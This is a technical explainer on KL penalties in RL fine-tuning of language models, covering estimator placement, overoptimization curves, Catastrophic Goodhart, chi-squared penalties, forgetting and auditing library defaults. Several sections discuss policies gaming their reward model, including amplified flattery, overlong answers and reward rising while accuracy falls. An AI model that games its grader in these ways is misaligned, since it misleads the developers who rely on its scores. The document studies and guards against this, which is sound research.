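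For a single choice, k2 in the loss and k1 in the reward have the same average gradient, so it is still puzzling that k2 in the loss scored lower than k3 in the loss in one study while k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss in the other. A difference in β can't fully explain this, because k1 in the reward kept its advantage at high values of β. But the two versions are not equivalent for long responses, because the usual k2 loss ignores each token's effect on later divergence and has no baseline. The studies also used different Qwen models. None of the four studies directly compared k2 in the loss with k1 in the reward in a run with a reward.

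### Adding k3 to both the reward and the loss

The most informative comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators* separates the effect of the gradient from that of the estimator. Each run trains Qwen for 150 updates at β = 0.1 and adds the same estimate, either k1 or k3, to both the reward and the loss. This gives the correct gradient on fresh samples.

During training, both versions performed about as well as k1 in the reward alone and better than k3 in the loss alone. In the final tests, k1 in the reward was best on mathematics, and k3 in both the reward and the loss was best on the science questions. Every version with a correct gradient scored higher than k3 in the loss alone.

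Training collapsed when k3 was only in the reward, yet adding k3 to the reward improved the result when k3 was also in the loss. The derivation predicts this, because the forward-KL parts of the two gradients cancel. It is hard to explain if k3 is simply a bad estimator. The test covers one model, one value of β and a short run, and it measured accuracy instead of drift. It still supports the mathematics more directly than the comparison between k1 and k3 does.

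Yao and colleagues found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward-KL one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggested that the forward KL kept the policy's output too random for mathematics. *A Comedy of Estimators* reports that the more accurate version in its Qwen runs also had less random output, which fits this suggestion, but it states that the difference in randomness does not directly explain the difference in accuracy.

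Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they compared the two directions of the KL penalty, but they updated the reference along with the policy, so their comparison may not apply to a fixed reference.

### Training on stale samples

In its asynchronous runs, *A Comedy of Estimators* let the model that generated the text lag about ten updates behind the one being trained. The paper used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, with 16 responses per prompt. None of the four combinations of estimator and placement gives the exact gradient under these conditions.

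Training was unstable without a penalty. Adding k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilized it, but adding k1 to the loss or k3 to the reward did not. In the final tests of Qwen2.5-7B, training with k1 in the reward again gave higher scores on every task than training with k3 in the loss.

On-policy training was stable without a penalty, so k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward must have caused the instability in those runs. Asynchronous training was already unstable without a penalty, and at β = 0.005 these two versions may have been too weak or too misdirected to stabilize it.

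k3 in the loss can stabilize training even though stale samples distort its strength, because in the ordinary cases it still pulls toward the reference. k1 in the reward has the further benefit that the importance weights apply to it as part of the advantage. In a milder test with four updates per batch, Qwen also remained stable with k1 in the reward. The same number of updates had led to collapse with k1 in the loss.

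The penalty can restrict training even when the run is stable. *A Comedy of Estimators* cites earlier work that found that regularly resetting the reference can close the performance gap between training with and without the penalty. The stabilizing effect may therefore depend less on staying near the original model than on having some nearby reference during each stretch of training.

### Comparing drift fairly

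Only Tang and Munos measured the divergence that the penalty is meant to limit, the reverse KL of whole responses. The other experiments used different measures, and the choice of measure can change how the versions rank. For example, k3 in the loss looks better when the test uses the forward KL than when it uses the reverse KL. The estimate that a run records for its own penalty can be a less reliable measure than either. In the diffusion model experiment, it took negative values, which are impossible for a KL divergence.

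The same β can produce penalties of different strengths in different versions, so using one value for all of them doesn't make the comparison fair. A better experiment would train each version at several values of β, record both directions of the KL on fresh samples, and compare the versions at equal drift as well as at equal reward. It would also repeat each run, since several of the differences came from sudden instabilities that might not occur again.

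The existing runs also cover a narrow range of conditions. The policies had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Apart from the diffusion model, they trained for at most a few hundred updates where the papers give a number, while reasoning models can train for thousands. Almost all the tasks were mathematics or puzzles, and a program checked the answers. The exception is the LoRA trial of 2023, whose policy learned from a model of human preferences. Developers still commonly use a KL penalty when they train with a preference model, which is also where a policy can gain the most reward from text that the grader wrongly favors.

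## Whether a small divergence prevents overoptimization and forgetting

A small divergence limits how often the policy can produce outputs that its reference almost never produces, but not how large the grader's scoring errors on those outputs can be. In the best-known experiments on overoptimization, a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. Forgetting also tends to grow with divergence, but there is little evidence that adding a penalty prevents it.

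### What closeness guarantees

Suppose a behavior appears in a fraction q of the reference model's responses and a fraction p of the policy's. Whatever else has changed, the reverse KL is at least

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A given divergence therefore sets an upper bound on p. The table shows this bound for a behavior that is very rare under the reference and for one that is fairly common.

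| Reverse KL of whole responses | Ceiling if q is one in a million | Ceiling if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 14% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 26% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 69% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 100% |

At 10 nats, which Ziegler and colleagues used as a target, the policy could show a behavior in three quarters of its responses that the reference shows in one in a million. A small divergence gives a strong guarantee only well below 1 nat, and few useful training runs stay that close over a whole response. But these are worst cases, and training doesn't search for the worst policy at a given distance. Experiments have to measure how much quality a policy loses as it moves away from the reference.

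### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this loss without paying people to judge every checkpoint. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

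They optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the reverse KL, the curves that fitted the gold score were

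best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the methods and depend on the proxy. By these formulas, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to zero at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

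These smooth curves are averages over many questions, and results for individual questions are erratic. For the question of what is full of holes but still holds water, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring response out of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34.

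Larger proxies and more training data postponed the decline, so no single divergence is safe for every reward model. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can increase its KL without affecting either score, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behavior.

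### What the penalty added

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. The researchers varied the penalty coefficient in a separate test with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a proxy of the same size. A stronger penalty made the divergence level off sooner, and the gold score leveled off with it. At any given divergence, though, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The researchers compare the penalty's effect to early stopping.

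The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so the gap between the proxy and gold scores was larger with it. One possible reason is that the penalty discouraged changes to the policy that didn't raise the proxy score, so more of the divergence came from changes that did, but none of the extra proxy score reflected a higher gold score.

The paper places the penalty in the reward but doesn't name the estimator. It otherwise follows the InstructGPT setup, so the estimator was probably k1, which gives the correct gradient when the penalty is in the reward. The leveling off of the divergence also suggests that the penalty was pulling the policy back, so a faulty penalty is unlikely to explain the result. But the result comes from one pair of model sizes, and the researchers suspected that it was sensitive to their settings. PPO's clipping also slowed changes to the policy in every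 run, including those without a penalty.

Lambert states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, but this experiment contradicts that. A penalty can still be useful if nobody knows when to stop training. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that PPO produced a much better final policy with a KL penalty than without one. The policy trained without the penalty ended with high divergence and low quality. Early stopping might also have prevented this, so the two results are compatible.

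The same paper then trained its reward model to be pessimistic so that it would not overrate doubtful responses. With this reward model, PPO produced a good policy at a large divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) swept penalty coefficients and found that gold reward rose steadily only close to the starting policy. A method that instead estimated where the reward model had enough data avoided overoptimization at larger divergences. Distance from the reference is a rough proxy for whether the reward model is still reliable on the text the policy now writes.

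### Later versions of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the data don't establish that the logarithmic form is the right one.

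The closest recent follow-up, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asks how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy's divergence is K, its average gain in true reward is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. The best choice of t gives

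gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

This explains why gains start out proportional to the square root of the KL. The data sets a second limit. If there are M comparisons and a fraction p of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ · √(2 · log(1 + 2pM)). Beyond K ≈ log(pM), more divergence can't be expected to help. If p is 1, this threshold is about 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons, and doubling the data adds only 0.7 nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit on the gain by only 37%.

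The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold reward grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fit had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for a curve in log M and 0.571 for growth in proportion to M. The slow growth is therefore well supported, but the exact formula is less well supported because the first two fits are so close.

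Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the optimum under a KL penalty, without training any policies. Their theory limits the gain but doesn't imply a decline. In the construction that nearly attains the limit, the proxy is the expected true reward given the data, so optimizing it harder can stop raising the true reward but can't lower it. The falling gold scores require a proxy that is systematically wrong about some of the responses it favors.

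### A huge reward at almost no divergence

A fine-tuned model can in theory earn an enormous proxy reward without getting any better, even if its divergence from the reference is close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for graders whose errors are occasionally extreme. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

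A single response shows how it can happen. Suppose the reference writes it with probability 10⁻⁹, and the policy raises this to 10⁻³ while keeping the relative probabilities of all other responses. The reverse KL is

0.001 · log(1,000,000) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.013 nats

If the grader gives this response a score of a million, the average proxy reward rises by 1,000. The policy's other responses, 99.9% of its output, are no better than before. Even with a coefficient of β = 1,000, the KL penalty would subtract only 13 from the average reward.

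The theorem extends this to rewards without a maximum. It assumes that the proxy reward U is the true value V plus an error X. The main premise is that U has a heavy tail under the reference, meaning the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. The average reward under the reference must also be finite.

From these premises, Kwa and colleagues construct a policy for each large threshold t. It raises the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, for a constant c, and scales down the rest. Those responses each score more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. The cost is at most about

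(c/t) · log(1/Pr(U > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases. Since c can be any number, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence.

The table compares a heavy tail, Pr(U > t) = 1/t², with a light one, Pr(U > t) = e^(−t), for c = 10. The policies gain about 20 points of average reward with the heavy tail and 10 with the light one.

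| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

Showing that the reward is worthless also requires V to have a light tail. The most that V's average can rise then goes to zero as the divergence does, so the extreme scores must come from the error. In the limit, policies in this sequence have unlimited proxy reward but no more true value than the reference.

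For language models, the proof also assumes that adding a token to a text has a predictable result and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold in ordinary RLHF. The proof doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

### Whether real graders have this flaw

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A policy would have to write a billion responses, on average, to produce one with a probability of 10⁻⁹. It could produce one sooner if milder versions of the same text also scored too well, because training would then make each successive version more likely. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and divergence would grow together more often than the divergence would vanish.

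The theorem doesn't apply if the reward is limited to a fixed range. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average score to √(KL/2), which is 0.08 for a divergence of 0.013 nats. The same limit applies to the true value if it also lies between 0 and 1, so the policy can't lose much real quality at that divergence. At 2 nats, however, the limit reaches 1, which is no constraint because the average can't change by more than that anyway. Bounded rewards rule out catastrophe when the divergence is close to zero, but they don't rule out ordinary overoptimization at the divergences most policies reach. Clipping the reward to keep it bounded can also distort the goal. For example, if a trading agent is rewarded for clipped profits, all losses beyond the clipping point get the same reward.

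If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. This result requires independence. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of true value but is large only for mediocre responses. Selecting for an extreme proxy score then selects mediocre responses, and the average true value falls back to its starting value of zero.

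They also examined two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, so their tail was light. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be more than 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

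Catastrophic Goodhart is thus unlikely to explain overoptimization in models like these, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. The researchers instead suspect that the error and the true value are dependent, so that the texts that a grader most overrates tend to be bad. Gao and colleagues reached a similar view from their curves, because independent, normally distributed noise would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never make it fall.

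### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

The reverse KL is cheap to evade in the example because it charges only for the logarithm of the probability ratio. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose charging for the ratio itself. The relevant quantity is

C = E[π/π_ref]

with responses drawn from the policy. C is 1 when the two models are equal, and C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference. (Huang and colleagues use half this value.) The response that rose from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ has a ratio of a million, so C is about 1,000 although the KL is only 0.013 nats.

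This quantity limits how far a reward model's errors can grow as the policy moves. If the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on text from the reference, its average error on text from the policy is at most ε · √C. In the example, an error of a million on a response with probability 10⁻⁹ gives ε ≈ 32, and √C is also about 32, so the bound is 1,000, which is exactly the false gain. Tang and colleagues use the same inequality and add a factor for differences between the prompts used to train the reward model and those later given to the policy.

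The KL divergence sets no upper limit on C, but C is at least e^KL. At 10 nats, √C is at least 148, so the inequality allows the reward model to be 148 times less accurate on the policy's text than on the reference's. No guarantee of this kind is useful for a policy that has moved this far, whichever penalty its developers used.

The two penalties also lead to different policies. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the optimum under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about e^(R_max/β). Under the chi-squared penalty, the limit is about 1 + R_max/β. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11. The earlier greetings example, where the reference assigns 50% to "Hello", 49% to "Hi" and 1% to "Ahoy", shows the effect at β = 0.25.

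| Penalty | "Ahoy" earns one point more | "Hi" earns one point less |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 36% | 1.7% |
| Chi-squared | 5.0% | 0% |
| Both added together | 3.7% | 8.2% |

The first column gives the optimal probability of "Ahoy" and the second that of "Hi". The chi-squared penalty does much more to keep a rare response rare, but it can eliminate a common one entirely. Huang and colleagues therefore add back the KL penalty, which prevents any probability from being exactly zero. The combined penalty keeps rare responses rare without eliminating common ones. If "Ahoy" deserves its extra point, the model should say it more often than it will under this penalty.

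Their method, χPO, applies the combined penalty to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of preference pairs without a reward model or any sampling. It changes one line of the code, replacing the log-ratio with the ratio plus the log-ratio. With n comparisons and a suitable β, they prove that the policy's true reward falls short of that of any comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to

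√(C*/n)

where C* is the value of C for the comparison policy. The trained policy is thus nearly as good as any policy whose typical responses are well covered by the data, even if the data say little about other policies. Ordinary DPO has no such guarantee, because it can settle on a poorly covered response that the data happen to make look good.

The proof assumes that the preference data come from the reference, that preferences follow a standard model based on a single underlying reward, and that the set of policies considered includes the optimum. The constant factor in the guarantee grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, and the best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know. Huang and colleagues prove that a guarantee of this form is impossible for preferences that no single reward can describe.

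They tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a model of about one billion parameters. The table gives the share of comparisons won against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO held up far better with a weak penalty or long training. At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference was within the noise. χPO also stayed closer to the reference in KL at the same β, so part of its advantage may come from being a stronger penalty overall. A comparison at equal KL would separate the two explanations.

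In on-policy training, a developer could subtract β times the ratio from the reward or put the ratio in the loss. Each gives exactly half the gradient of C, so both pull the policy back. But the gradient would be noisy, because a response with a log-ratio of 10 has a ratio of about 22,000, and a few such responses would dominate a batch. Huang and colleagues' experiments used only fixed preference data, so they don't show whether this would work.

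### Forgetting

The other reason to stay near the reference is to keep the abilities that training doesn't reward. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that the divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets about other tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They did dozens of runs for each task with different settings, some using supervised fine-tuning on example answers and others using GRPO. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks.

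The models trained with GRPO had forgotten much less at the same performance on the new task. To find out why, the researchers used a problem small enough that they could train a network on it to completion. They taught a three-layer network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many different policies had perfect accuracy.

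In the small network, forgetting on the clothing task followed a single curve when plotted against the divergence on the digits, whatever the training method. The forward KL predicted forgetting best, with an R² of 0.96, followed by the reverse KL at 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models, the R² for the divergence was 0.71. Lambert quotes the 0.96 in his summary without mentioning that it comes from the small network.

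The researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the small network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on where the model ends up than on the training method. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the model close to where it started because it reweights responses the model already gives. For pass/fail rewards, Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying conditions, that it converges to the closest policy that always succeeds.

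None of their GRPO runs had a KL penalty, so the study doesn't show whether adding one reduces forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing GRPO at β = 0.05 with GRPO at β = 0. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was about the same with and without the penalty, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. If they used GRPO's usual penalty, k3 in the loss, the comparison doesn't test the intended reverse-KL gradient. Even without a penalty, though, GRPO caused little forgetting, so any penalty had little to improve.

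Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it trains on the model's own responses, not because of the penalty or the way GRPO calculates advantages. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass over the data. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' explanation that training on such data keeps the model close to its reference. Some later work treats the link between divergence and forgetting as settled. For example, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes it when deriving how much forgetting a self-training method will cause.

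No theorem connects a small divergence on one task to less forgetting on others. Two models could agree on every mathematics prompt and differ completely on other prompts. The link presumably exists because the model uses the same weights for all tasks, but Shenfeld and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown. They also haven't tested the link on the largest models.

### Which failures an accurate penalty can reduce

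An accurate reverse-KL penalty is most useful against text that the reference would almost never write. A model that always wrote the highest-scoring sequence Kwa and colleagues found would diverge from the reference by about 1,340 nats. Even at β = 0.01, the penalty would be 13 points, several times what the sequence could gain. Penalizing the ratio would protect further when a rare response has an extreme score.

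The penalty does little to stop a policy from amplifying faults that the reference already has. If 10% of the reference's responses flatter the user and the grader rewards flattery, a policy that always flatters can be as little as 2.3 nats away, which gives a penalty of only 0.023 points at β = 0.01. Excessive length is another such fault. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where short ones would have been better, and if the reference sometimes writes long answers, a policy can adopt that habit with little penalty.

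Correcting such faults requires a better grader, which can be obtained, for example, by retraining the reward model on new judgments of the policy's current responses. If the constants in Gao and colleagues' curve stay the same and d adds up across rounds, doing this in k equal rounds raises the predicted gold score by b · d · log k. Their gold model can't be used to detect errors in the human judgments, and a penalty can't correct those errors either.

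The penalty acts only on the prompts used in training, which limits its protection against forgetting. InstructGPT had a KL penalty in its reward and still got worse on public language benchmarks. To counter this, its developers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates. Unlike the penalty, this trains the model directly on text from outside the new task.

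## Checking whether a trained model has stayed near its reference

The KL curve in a training log is weak evidence of how far a model has moved from its reference, because it comes from the same code that may have applied the penalty wrongly. A better audit involves reading that code and then measuring the divergence on fresh samples from the finished model. This requires the final weights, the original reference model and a few hundred responses. The audit should also include behavioral tests, since rare changes may barely affect the average divergence.

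### Reading the code

The place to start is the full configuration saved by the run, because a launch script shows only the settings that someone changed. The auditor then follows one batch of log-probabilities through the code to answer six questions:

1. Is β above zero, and does the reference hold the original weights or a later copy of the policy?
2. Which estimate does the code use, and does it go into the reward or the loss?
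3. Does the code clamp or clip the log-ratio?
4. Does the code normalize the reward before or after subtracting the penalty?
5. Does an importance weight multiply the penalty, and does the code differentiate that weight?
6. Does the code sum the penalty over a response or average it, and which tokens does it count?

A per-token figure in the log depends on how it was averaged. Suppose two responses each have a total log-ratio of 10 nats, one over 100 tokens and the other over 1,900. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 0.01 nats per token, but averaging within each response first, then across the two, gives 0.053. For a model that uses tools, the token count should leave out text the tools return, because the policy did not write it.

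A stop-gradient in a helper function is easy to overlook, so a small numerical test is worth running. The two-token example works well. The auditor builds ten one-token responses, nine with A and one with B, and sets the policy's probabilities to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the reference's to 0.5 for each. The auditor then sets the grader's scores to zero, turns off advantage normalization, and uses the code to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to A's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

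This gradient divided by β should be +0.198. A value of +0.400 suggests that k3 is in the loss, while a value of zero suggests that k1 is in the loss or that the penalty never reaches the weights. A negative value means the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference, as k2 and k3 do in the reward. The auditor then turns normalization back on and multiplies β by ten. If the gradient doesn't grow tenfold, normalization has altered the effect of β.

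### Current library defaults

The table's settings for TRL come from Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, those for verl from its *Config Explanation*, and those for OpenRLHF from its *RL Training Guide*. The setting for Open Instruct, the training library of the research institute Ai2, comes from Lambert's 2026 lecture.

| Library | Version or date | Default penalty | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
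| TRL, GRPO trainer | Development version, latest stable release 1.6.0 | None (β = 0) | k3 in the loss |
| verl | October 1, 2026 | None (both switches off) | k1 if in the reward, k3 if in the loss |
| OpenRLHF | Version 0.10.2 | In the reward, β = 0.01 | k1 recommended in the reward, k2 or k3 in the loss |
| Open Instruct | 2026 | In the loss, β = 0.05 | Logs three estimates |

With TRL's default settings, GRPO doesn't load a reference model or log the KL, so a missing KL curve isn't evidence that the policy stayed close to its reference. Lambert shows an Open Instruct run with β = 0 in which the KL rose and then fluctuated over about a million episodes. Users who copy a recipe can also change β from its default without noticing. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* sets β to 0.001, based on a recipe from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce DeepSeek-R1.

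If the user turns the penalty on, TRL's GRPO trainer applies k3 without an importance weight unless `use_bias_correction_kl` is on. TRL's other main online method, RLOO, instead sums k1 over the response and subtracts it from the reward before calculating a leave-one-out baseline, according to Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*. When RLOO reuses a batch, it takes the log-ratio from the older policy that generated the text, so the penalty can't reflect any drift that happens while training on that batch.

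The verl documentation lists the coefficient in the reward as 0.005 in the sample configuration but 0.001 in the explanation below it. The coefficient in the loss is 0.001 in both. verl also lets users add a plus sign to the name of the estimate used in the loss. With `k3+`, the code reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. A run with `k3` and a run with `k3+` can therefore produce similar logs even though one penalizes the forward KL and the other the reverse KL.

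OpenRLHF warns users who combine an estimator with the wrong placement. Its usual GRPO setup puts k3 in the loss, while its default recipe for reasoning models puts k2 there with a coefficient of only 0.00001. The appendix of *A Comedy of Estimators* lists the settings that put k1 in the reward in verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL. The OpenRLHF names it gives are out of date because version 0.10.2 removed them, according to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*. Users now set `--algo.kl.estimator k1` and leave out `--algo.kl.use_loss`. In SkyRL, they set `kl_estimator_type` to `k1` and `use_kl_in_reward` to true.

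The libraries also differ in how they combine tokens. The original GRPO loss averaged within each response first. TRL now averages over all the tokens in the batch by default, and verl's guide to its training parameters, *训练配置参数与指标说明*, also gives `token-mean` as the default. The main KL metric in Ai2's *Grouped Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* is a sum over the response, whereas TRL logs an average. The same model could therefore have a KL of 50 in one log and 0.05 in another.

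One of Open Instruct's optimizations can weaken the penalty. Its faster GRPO script skips any group in which every answer gets the same score, because the reward contributes no gradient for such a group. When the penalty is in the loss, skipping the group also removes the penalty's gradient. The penalty then doesn't restrain the policy on questions it always gets right, even though training on other questions can still change its answers to them.

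### Measuring the divergence on fresh samples

The auditor samples responses from the final policy at temperature 1, with top-k and top-p sampling off, so that the model's probabilities are unchanged. The auditor then uses the same software to score each response under both models and adds up the log-ratios of the response's tokens, including the token that ends it. The average of these totals is the k1 estimate of the reverse KL.

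Existing validation samples may not be suitable for this check. By default, verl validates with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. In the two-token example, greedy decoding would produce only A, and the average log-ratio would be 0.588 instead of 0.368.

TRL limits responses to 256 tokens by default, so a log from a run with that limit doesn't measure divergence in later text. At 0.05 nats per token, a 256-token response has a total divergence of about 13 nats, and a 2,000-token response has 100. The audit should use responses as long as those the model will write in practice, and report the total divergence as well as the average per token.

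At the same rate, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 50 nats. Suppose the totals vary between responses with a standard deviation of 20 nats. The standard error of the average is this figure divided by the square root of the number of independent responses:

20 / √400 = 1 nat

With 400 responses, the 95% confidence interval is about 48 to 52 nats. With 100 responses, the standard error would be 2 nats, and reducing it to 0.5 nats would take 1,600 responses.

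This formula assumes one response per prompt. Several responses to the same prompt tend to have similar divergences, so they add less information. With P prompts and K responses to each, the standard error is

√( σ_b²/P + σ_w²/(P·K) )

where σ_b is the standard deviation between prompts and σ_w the standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. If σ_b is 12 nats and σ_w is 16, the overall standard deviation is still 20. But 100 prompts with four responses each give a standard error of 1.44 nats, compared with 1 nat for 400 prompts with one response each.

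The auditor should also calculate the exact KL at each position of the same responses by summing over the vocabulary. This estimate is less noisy, and the auditor can use it to check the sampling by subtracting each response's exact sum from its k1 total. The differences should average close to zero if the text came from the distribution that the code scored. An average more than about two standard errors from zero suggests a wrong temperature, a leftover top-p setting or a mismatch between the generating and scoring software. Both estimates are then unreliable, because the exact sum is also calculated on text from the wrong distribution.

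A second control is to score the responses twice with the reference model, loading it once through the policy's code path and once through the reference's. Every log-ratio should be zero apart from rounding. If any are not, the two paths differ in something such as the numerical format, the prompt template or dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

Evaluators should then repeat the whole measurement on prompts outside the training set and report the result for each kind of prompt separately. A model trained on mathematics might have moved 5 nats from its reference on mathematics and 40 on requests for advice, and the second figure would not appear in the training log.

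No single divergence threshold defines "near", because a useful limit depends on the length of the responses and on what the developer wants to rule out. The developer should therefore choose the limit before seeing the result. Even 0.05 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over a 1,000-token response, and a divergence that large rules out almost no rare behavior by itself.

### What the average leaves out

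A few responses can be extremely unlikely under the reference without raising the average much. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a log-ratio of 500 nats and the rest average 50. The rare responses raise the true average by only 0.45 nats, less than half the standard error with 400 samples. A sample of 400 also has a 67% chance of containing none of them.

The auditor should plot the totals and read the responses with the largest ones. But if a behavior appears in none of 400 responses, the auditor can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than about 0.75% of responses to similar prompts. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 responses. For serious but rare failures, writing prompts that are likely to provoke them is more efficient.

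Samples from the policy also can't show what it has stopped writing. Suppose the reference solves a type of problem by one method 10% of the time, and the policy now uses that method once in a million attempts but keeps the other methods in the same relative proportions. The reverse KL is only 0.11 nats, while the forward KL is 1.06 nats, and 400 samples from the policy would almost certainly not include the method.

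To measure the forward KL, the auditor samples responses from the reference, scores them under both models, and averages log(π_ref/π). About 40 of 400 responses would use the abandoned method, and each would have a log-ratio of 11.5 nats. The standard error of the average would be about 0.17 nats, so the loss of the method would be easy to detect. Reading the responses with the largest log-ratios would also show what the policy has lost.

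### Comparing behavior

KL doesn't distinguish between changes in probability that alter an answer's meaning and those that alter only its punctuation. The audit should therefore compare the two models' answers to the same prompts. Raters who don't know which model wrote which answer can judge quality, and simple counts can track length, repetition, refusals and unsupported flattery. Tests of abilities that training didn't reward show whether the model has lost any of them.

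Scores from the grader used in training aren't enough to evaluate the trained model. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When the reward rises and evaluation scores drop, Verma first inspects the components of the reward and audits the model's behavior.

Behavioral tests need enough examples too. Verma also reports that the ranking in one comparison changed when the sample grew from 36 examples to 500. For a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 independent examples and 2.2 with 500. Both models should answer the same prompts, which removes much of the variation caused by differences in prompt difficulty.

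### Diagnosing common symptoms

A negative KL in the log may be noise. With 256 responses and a standard deviation of 20 nats, the standard error is 1.25 nats, so noise could easily produce a value of −1 but is unlikely to produce −5. To find the cause of a clearly negative value, the auditor draws fresh samples from the same checkpoint and calculates both k1 and the exact sum. If the two agree and are positive, the training batch probably came from a different distribution, such as an older policy. If k1 is close to minus the exact sum, the code has swapped the two models.

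k3 hides the same mistake because it can't be negative. The function documented by PyTorch leaves it to the caller to pass the two sets of log-probabilities in the right order. In the two-token example, swapping them gives an average of 0.272 instead of 0.368. The result looks plausible, but comparing it with the exact sum exposes the error.

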